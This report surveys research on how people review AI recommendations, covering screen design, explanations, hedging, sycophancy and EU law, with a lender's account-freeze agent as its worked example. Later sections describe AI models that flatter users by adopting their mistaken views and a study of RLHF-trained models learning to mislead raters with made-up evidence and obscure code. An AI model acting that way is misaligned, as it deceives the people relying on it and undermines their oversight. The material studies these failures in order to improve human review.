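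Reviewers also need to know which considerations justify an override. One of the Greek teachers asked how to mark a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Raising that child's mark would be selective, and many people would call it humane. A school that permits it should do so openly and for every child at similar risk, or each teacher's sympathies will decide who benefits. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

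Employers could instead hide the borrower's name, sex and nationality from the reviewer. This would make it harder for her to apply a stereotype, though other details in the file may reveal the borrower's group. It would also stop her noticing that the agent treats a group unfairly, so somebody else would have to check for that.

An auditor checking a reviewer for prejudice should compare how often she cancels and adds account freezes for each group, among accounts with similar scores. If she cancels 6% of freezes in one group and 3% in another, the auditor needs about 750 proposed freezes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An employee who reviews 300 proposals a day, divided evenly between the groups, would get through that many in five days. A judge might take years to make as many decisions, so a court system would have to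 pool the decisions of many judges and compare defendants within each county, to avoid mistaking differences between courts for prejudice.

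## How the layout and order of the screen change decisions

An employee can decide the same case differently depending on how her screen presents it. Suppose the lender's screen shows "Freeze account: 91% confident" in large type, followed by a short explanation. The cursor starts on the Approve button, so pressing Enter freezes the account and brings up the next proposal. The Reject button opens a form for entering a reason, and the borrower's payment history is in another tab. The designers may have made these choices to process cases faster, but each one makes a particular mistake more likely.

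### Advice before or after the reviewer's own judgement

If the employee sees the AI's advice first, she may anchor on it and look for evidence in the file that supports it, which makes her more likely to accept wrong advice. Having to record her own answer first makes her more likely to overrule correct advice, because she may defend her answer when the AI disagrees.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *AI & Society*) reviewed 35 studies. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestion before judging were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in medical diagnosis. Showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy, but it also gave wrong advice more influence. People who judged first stuck to their own answer if the AI contradicted it, and came to trust the AI too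 much if it agreed with them.

The effect of order depends on how much time people have. Romeo and Conti also describe work by Cao and colleagues, who found that people anchored more on an AI's advice when they had little time to decide after seeing it. More time with the case beforehand made them more willing to trust their own judgment. An employee with a minute and a half for each proposal has little time before or after seeing the advice, so a lender that wants independent first answers may have to ask for them on only some cases.

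### Default buttons and the effort of an override

If the cursor starts on Approve and Enter also brings up the next case, a careless keystroke counts as the employee's decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the gate then works almost like a switch. This default makes her more likely to accept mistaken freezes, while starting on Reject would make her more likely to cancel correct ones. A screen with no default at least requires her to choose.

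The evidence on effort is more direct than the evidence on default buttons. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Suppose approving a freeze takes one click and rejecting it takes three minutes of typing. If an employee doubts 20 of her 300 proposals that day, rejecting all 20 would take her an hour. She has a reason to reject only the few she is sure are wrong, and if she does, the lender will record the rest of the 20 as cases where she agreed with the AI.

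Requiring some effort to override the AI may be useful, because it also discourages overrides based on a weak feeling. A lender could require equal effort for either decision by having employees select the missed payment that justifies a freeze before approving it, or the evidence against the freeze before rejecting it. This might slow careless approvals without making it harder to reject a freeze than to approve one, though employees could learn to click the first item on the list.

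### What evidence the screen shows

Hiding the payment history in another tab makes the employee more likely to accept advice that the file contradicts. Skitka's flight-simulator and written-scenario experiments, described earlier, are consistent with this.

Summarizing data can also make people check an AI's recommendations less. Kupfer and colleagues tested dashboards that help HR staff select job applicants. Romeo and Conti report that people checked less when the charts combined more data, although their decisions did not get worse. People who checked the recommendations more thoroughly were more accurate. Telling people that the AI might be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

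Highlighting part of the evidence can lead a reviewer to miss the rest. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to make radiologists report disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas. Similarly, if a loan screen highlights three missed payments, a reviewer could miss the note further down about the bank's payment failure.

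### What a confidence figure does

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 proposals marked "90%" are right. The nine-to-one threshold for overriding a 90% accurate AI, explained in the section on overruling, depends on calibration. If only 70% of proposals marked "90%" are right, the true threshold is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to one.

Suppose the employee finds evidence that is five times as common among wrongful freezes as among justified ones. If she believes the 90% figure, she will approve the freeze, although it is about 68% likely to be wrong. She will therefore accept wrong advice if the figure is too high and overrule correct advice if it is too low.

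Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI that predicted well but had poorly calibrated confidence scores, a common problem in neural networks. They had to adjust the scores using separate data before running their experiments. On all three tasks tested, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found this result, called complementarity, to be unusual. Bansal's team had chosen conditions that favoured it, using an AI about as accurate as the people and telling participants after each question whether they were right.

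### Why explanations often fail

An AI's explanations help a reviewer reject wrong advice only if the reasons given for that advice are visibly bad and the reviewer reads them closely. Many researchers expected explanations to help because reviewers could judge the advice by its reasons.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with 1,626 people. In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words that supported the AI's answer for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

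The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot these mistakes easily, and Bansal's team suggest that seeing a few obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

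An explanation of a wrong answer can be persuasive because everything in it is true. If a book review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, an AI that wrongly labels it positive can highlight a sentence of praise as its explanation. A reader may stop there and miss the ending.

Bansal's team also tried highlighting the words supporting each answer in a different colour. A further version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly; someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. For the reviews, one of the researchers tried to improve the explanations by choosing the highlighted passages by hand. More people then called the AI's help useful (70% for the beer reviews, compared with 57% for confidence alone), but they were not significantly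 more accurate.

In their *AI & Society* review, Romeo and Conti similarly conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve their decisions. Their evidence is mostly different, since they excluded conference papers such as Bansal's. Changing the length of an explanation is not a simple fix, because Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people, while Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones made people most likely to follow wrong advice. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage people to check the AI.

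### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong AI advice when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as answering the question. For example, someone who wants to check an AI's written argument about a passage still has to read the passage.

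In one experiment, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake without solving the maze.

In the first of five experiments, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The drawn route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, it reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit and appeared to make their answers more accurate. Solving a large maze without the route takes a long time, but following the route is still fairly quick.

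Later experiments varied how hard it was to check an answer and how much people earned for being right. Showing the route reduced the acceptance of wrong answers more when the route was easier to follow. A list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to check than a line because people had to trace it on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. These results are evidence against the idea that people accept wrong advice whatever the circumstances.

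On the lender's screen, "high risk because of irregular payments" is a poor explanation because the employee can check it only by reading the whole history. "Missed payments on 3 March and 2 April", with links to both entries, takes seconds to check. In the maze experiments, however, every wrong answer contained a visible fault, and a lender cannot count on that. Both payments may be missing because the bank's system failed on those days. The employee would then find the explanation correct and approve the freeze, even though the freeze is wrong.

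### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals, but overlooked it in the rest and suggested removing another.

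One forcing design asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion, then let them change it. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. One of the ordinary designs also gave the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

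| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more of the right advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs.

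The evidence that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing ones, and average preference was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on a correlation between trusting and liking a version more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. This could simply mean that people who trust an AI follow it more.

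The dislike was clearer among the half of participants who said they most enjoyed demanding thinking. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, yet benefited most from them. If an organisation lets staff choose their own screen, they might therefore reject the design that helps them most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

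### Physicians and a failing AI

Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help physicians and medical students when the AI was malfunctioning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

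The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, physicians who judged each recording before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first.

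This does not establish that judging first made physicians worse. The gap between the two groups changed significantly across the blocks, but the paper does not report a separate test of the last block. A simple calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a difference of 12.5 percentage points in that block, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 27. Averaged over all four blocks, the groups did not differ significantly. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice.

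The first answers of physicians who judged first did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so even they often had the right answer and gave it up. They lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

Given what the researchers had told them, it was reasonable for the physicians to change their answers. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and thinks her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, she would expect the AI to be right and herself wrong in 192, and the reverse in 32. When they disagree, she should conclude that the AI is right about 86% of the time. A physician who reasons this way will defer to a broken AI even if she records her own answer first, unless she learns that the AI is no longer right 96% of the time.

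The meal experiment and the heart-sound trial agree that forcing people to think did not improve overall accuracy. They differ on whether it helped when the AI was wrong, and several differences between them could explain this:

- The meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a person could compare the list with the picture and see what was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict, and listening again gave physicians the same evidence as before.
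- The meal AI was wrong at a steady rate, whereas the heart-sound AI began well and then failed. The physicians had also heard a high accuracy figure, which the description of the meal experiment does not mention.
- The meal result combines three forcing designs, and only one of them asked for an answer first. The three did not differ significantly from each other, but the result is weaker evidence for judging first than for forcing functions in general.

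The heart-sound trial was also small, with 24 people in each group, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Testing both orders on one task, with and without an explanation that people can check, would show which of these differences matters.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A screen could also show no advice when the AI is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefit by assuming that people who get no advice on a case will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in the United States.

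The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which makes it hard to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the screen replaced the predictions most likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

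| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when they saw the wrong predictions, and withholding those predictions recovered five of those points. Unneeded treatment fell almost to its original level, but clinicians still left about as many conditions untreated as the group that saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. The cases without AI always came first, so some of that increase could reflect tiredness or practice rather than the message.

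Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. To try to prevent this, the researchers had required clinicians to confirm, before continuing, that a withheld prediction did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out. The form also made them rate the likelihood of all three conditions, so requiring an answer was not enough. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still on the screen may also have made those conditions easier to think of.

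Experience with such tools might help. Among clinicians who had not used them in practice, the share of conditions left untreated was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI, compared with two points higher among those who had. But the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

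A system in real use would probably do worse than the one in the experiment, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Undertreatment may also be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients. A hospital should therefore count missed conditions separately before it treats hiding predictions as the safe option.

### A better screen for the lender

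On this evidence, the lender's screen should put the payment history and any notes on the same page as the proposal, ahead of the advice. Approve and Reject should take the same number of steps, and the cursor should start on neither. The confidence figure should come from the agent's recent record on similar accounts and change when that record changes. The explanation should link to specific entries that the employee can check in seconds. When the agent withholds its advice, the screen should show a notice that nobody has assessed the account yet, along with the evidence the employee needs to assess it.

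The case for asking employees to judge first is weaker. The lender could ask them to judge first on a random sample of accounts, which would also let it measure how well they decide without the agent.

Reviewers' preferences matter too, because people find ways around a screen that makes their work miserable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear account of their role, more insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers. These preferences come from four small workshops, and meeting them may not improve accuracy, since Bansal's participants also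 preferred explanations that did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Testing the screen with planted errors

A lender can test whether a new screen works by planting errors. It would take old accounts whose right outcome it now knows and give some of them wrong proposals copied from the agent's real mistakes. These need the same wording and range of confidence as the agent's usual proposals, so some should be wrong but confident. The system must also stop any planted freeze from affecting a real borrower.

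Employees should use the old and new screens on randomly chosen days, and decide some accounts without advice for comparison. The test should also include risky accounts that the agent failed to flag.

The lender needs about 100 planted errors for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong advice that employees correct. At a realistic error rate of one in 200, this would take 20,000 proposals per screen. Planting errors in 2% of proposals reduces the number to 5,000, or about 17 working days for one employee who reviews 300 a day. Employees will probably catch a smaller share in normal work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). The lender should also spread the test over many employees so that a few unusually careful or careless people don't determine the result.

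Planted errors do not show whether anyone would notice the whole system failing. Only six of the 48 people in the heart-sound trial mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. The hospital might detect the decline more easily than physicians could if it recorded the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. Suppose physicians are right 80% of the time alone and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings if it was 90% accurate, 50% if it was 50% accurate, and 80% if it was always wrong. An alarm set to go off when disagreement passed 40% would not depend on any physician's confidence in her own judgment.

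The lender must also measure how often employees overrule right proposals, because a screen can help them catch more errors and still make their decisions worse overall. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time. On the old screen, employees correct 40% of its errors and overrule 6% of its right proposals. On the new screen, they correct 60% and overrule 10%. For every 1,000 proposals, employees using the new screen leave 20 fewer errors uncorrected but overrule 36 more right proposals, so accuracy falls from 88.6% to 87%. The lender should adopt the new screen only if leaving an error in place does more than 1.8 times as much harm as overruling a right proposal.

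## How the AI's wording changes decisions

A language model gives its advice in prose. The lender's agent might write "Freeze this account, because the borrower has missed three payments", or "I'm not sure, but three missed payments may justify a freeze". Both recommend the same action on the same evidence, but an employee is probably more likely to check the second. The wording can help her judge how reliable the advice is, but it can also make weak advice sound strong.

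### Saying "I'm not sure"

Small differences in stated confidence can have large effects on how much people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same, yet the rates differed by 16 percentage points. A model that picks among these phrases by habit will change how much people rely on it for no good reason.

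*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges in an AI's answers help people reject the wrong ones. The study asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which got half the questions wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Participants could also look things up elsewhere.

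People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI scored 74.2%, mostly by searching the internet. The table shows estimates from a further, exploratory analysis.

| Correct final answers | AI right | AI wrong |
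|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped because the AI was wrong often enough for extra doubt to improve decisions overall. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would improve decisions only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, so a more accurate AI has to hedge selectively for the hedges to help.

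Models often have information about how likely their answers are to be right but don't convey it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read language models' answers and estimate the chance that each was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The figure was about 60% for people reading the models' ordinary explanations, and guessing would give 50%.

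Steyvers and colleagues then varied whether explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of a model always matching its wording to its internal confidence, they kept only the cases where the two matched. People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Each question had four options, so rejecting a wrong answer did not reveal the right one, as it had in Kim's experiment, and most participants lacked the knowledge to find it.

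### Length and conversation

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answer without making them better judges of it. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence rose with length, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%, on the measure above) than with bare statements (57%).

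This may explain why hedges worked less well in Kim's experiment than the figures in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggest. People still gave the AI's answer 73.4% of the time when it came with a first-person hedge. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since people who never saw the AI gave the same answer 58.4% of the time. But each hedge introduced a full reply with links to sources, and the reasons in a long reply can outweigh a few words of doubt at the start.

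In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with an AI changed people's minds substantially more often than a bare statement of its answer did. In their four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer.

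People learned to discount a bad adviser only if someone told them the right answers. With feedback after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people about as often (48%) as the one that was always right (38%). The lender's employee rarely learns how her decisions turned out, so she is more like the people who got no feedback.

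### When the AI agrees with the reviewer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answers they want, even at the expense of accuracy. It weakens review by making the reviewer's first opinion seem independently confirmed. Suppose the employee suspects that a borrower is hiding money and asks the agent whether the irregular payments look suspicious. A sycophantic agent agrees and lists reasons, and she wrongly believes that it reached the same conclusion independently of her.

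Suppose that, working alone, she is right about 70% of accounts and the agent is right about 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the agent judges independently and agrees with her, she has a 90% chance of being right. If it instead adopts her view in 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, she has only an 82% chance of being right when it agrees, though she can't see the difference in any single reply. In 100 accounts, she makes 30 mistakes. The independent agent would object to 24 of them and the sycophantic one to about 17.

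A rate of 30% is realistic for recent models. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models acted as clinicians for patients who believed a wrong diagnosis. After three turns of pressure, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the patient's belief was close to the right diagnosis. Under pressure, a model could also switch to a diagnosis other than the patient's. In the close cases, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time but adopted the patient's only 15.7% of the time.

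*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a sycophantic AI can mislead even a perfectly logical person. The person forms a hypothesis from limited evidence and tells the AI. A sycophantic AI replies with examples chosen to fit the hypothesis, whereas an unbiased one would draw examples from the world at large, some of which would count against the hypothesis if it were false. If the person takes the chosen examples for independent evidence, each one increases their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

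Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people using GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule. When the AI supplied even numbers chosen at random, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the ordinary chatbot, similar to the 8.4% with a version told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the versions told to be sycophantic.

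Sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the chat narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. When the AI was instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as among people who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the ordinary AI to widen the gap.

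Batista and Griffiths compared a chatbot with an unbiased source of examples, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. In the second experiment, the AI's replies favoured the user but still raised points that people had missed, which is enough to improve a decision someone would otherwise make alone. But a reviewer who consults an AI to catch her own mistakes needs it to disagree with her when she is wrong.

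An AI's agreement can also make people less willing to reconsider. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 804 people were given hypothetical conflicts where most outside readers thought the user was in the wrong. Participants who read an AI reply supporting the user rated themselves as more in the right than those who read a reply that did not. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, although this is only a correlation. An employee whose agent has just praised her judgement may be a poor choice to hear the borrower's complaint.

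She can reduce the problem by changing how she asks. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models advice from clinicians who favoured a wrong diagnosis. Three models were 7.9 to 56.3 percentage points more accurate when the advice named both the right and the wrong diagnosis than when it named only the wrong one. Much of this gain probably came from the right answer being easier to recognise than to produce, so it would be smaller for a lender, whose options are obvious. Even so, asking "Should we freeze this account or leave it open?" is safer than asking "This looks suspicious, doesn't it?"

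### Training on human approval

One source of sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

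*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training made models better at getting people to accept wrong answers. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people then judged the story answers, spending up to three minutes on each, and ten programming students judged the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained models cited made-up evidence more convincingly and wrote code that was harder to read but passed people's simple tests.

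A later re-examination casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that Wen's code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The second model, which scored the answers, never saw the story. As a result, the first model could only learn to make its answers sound correct.

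Chandna and colleagues re-ran one version with the missing text restored and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores for worse answers. They did not repeat the tests with people and left the programming task largely unexamined, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic because raters often can't check everything. People accepted more wrong answers from Wen's trained models, so the study is still a reason for caution about training on the approval of raters who can't see the evidence.

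Rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones is a partial remedy. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. If the lender retrains its agent, it should use what later happened to the accounts rather than whether employees clicked Approve. As with rejected job candidates, though, the lender can't see what would have happened to a frozen account without the freeze.

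### A finished answer or help with reasoning

The agent could recommend a freeze, or it could tell the employee how to reach her own decision, for example by checking whether the missed payments fall on days when the bank's system failed. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help in the form of instructions, direct answers or both. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), direct answers in that study were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on the system were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. The article does not give the size of these effects.

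An organisation that tests an AI for a few days would therefore see the faster work but could miss the later loss of vigilance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment that found a similar trade-off. In it, 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with access to a model's answers and citations, some of which were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the model when they should not have.

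Helping the employee reason through a decision has its own risks. She has little time for each proposal, and following instructions takes longer than reading an answer. The agent also chooses which questions to raise. If it suggests only checks that could support a freeze, she will do all the work herself and still reach the conclusion it favoured.

### Advising someone who has the final say

Developers can set guidelines for how a model should address the person who decides. Microsoft's design guidance suggests first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that…", to discourage people from relying too much on an AI. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. A model that leaves the decision to a person should state its doubts, disagree openly and avoid manipulation. These aims can conflict with each other and with usefulness.

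In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none). A developer that wants customers therefore has a reason to make its model sound sure. But if a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

Open disagreement can turn into pressure, and Jones and colleagues showed that an AI that keeps arguing can talk people out of right answers. But an AI that drops its objection when the employee repeats herself provides no check on her. It could instead state its disagreement once, point to the entry in the file that supports it, and change its recommendation only if she supplies new evidence. Developers have less commercial reason to make an AI sycophantic than hedging might suggest, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic AI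 less and thought it less useful.

The lender can test its agent for sycophancy before employees use it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 other models by sending each the same questions twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other. The lender could similarly submit several hundred old accounts twice, once with a note that the employee favours a freeze and once with a note that she opposes it. If the recommendation often changes with the note, the lender should withhold the employee's opinion until the agent has made its recommendation.

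## Who answers for the decision, and what the law asks of the reviewer

If the lender freezes an account by mistake, the borrower may want to know who made the decision, ask for a review and hold someone responsible. European law gives borrowers some rights to do this, but those rights depend partly on what the employee did before she clicked Approve.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly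 consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could try to avoid it by letting its agent decide everything and paying an employee to click Approve. European data-protection regulators reject this. Their guidance, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's regulator likewise says Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has "rubber-stamped".

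Some of this guidance treats very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. That is a poor test when the AI is accurate. If 297 of 300 proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 297 and a reviewer who never reads them approves 300. A reviewer who wanted to look independent could reject three at random and match the perfect reviewer's approval rate.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked at how much influence a credit score had. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly explained how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its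 clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a problem: if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants might get no explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

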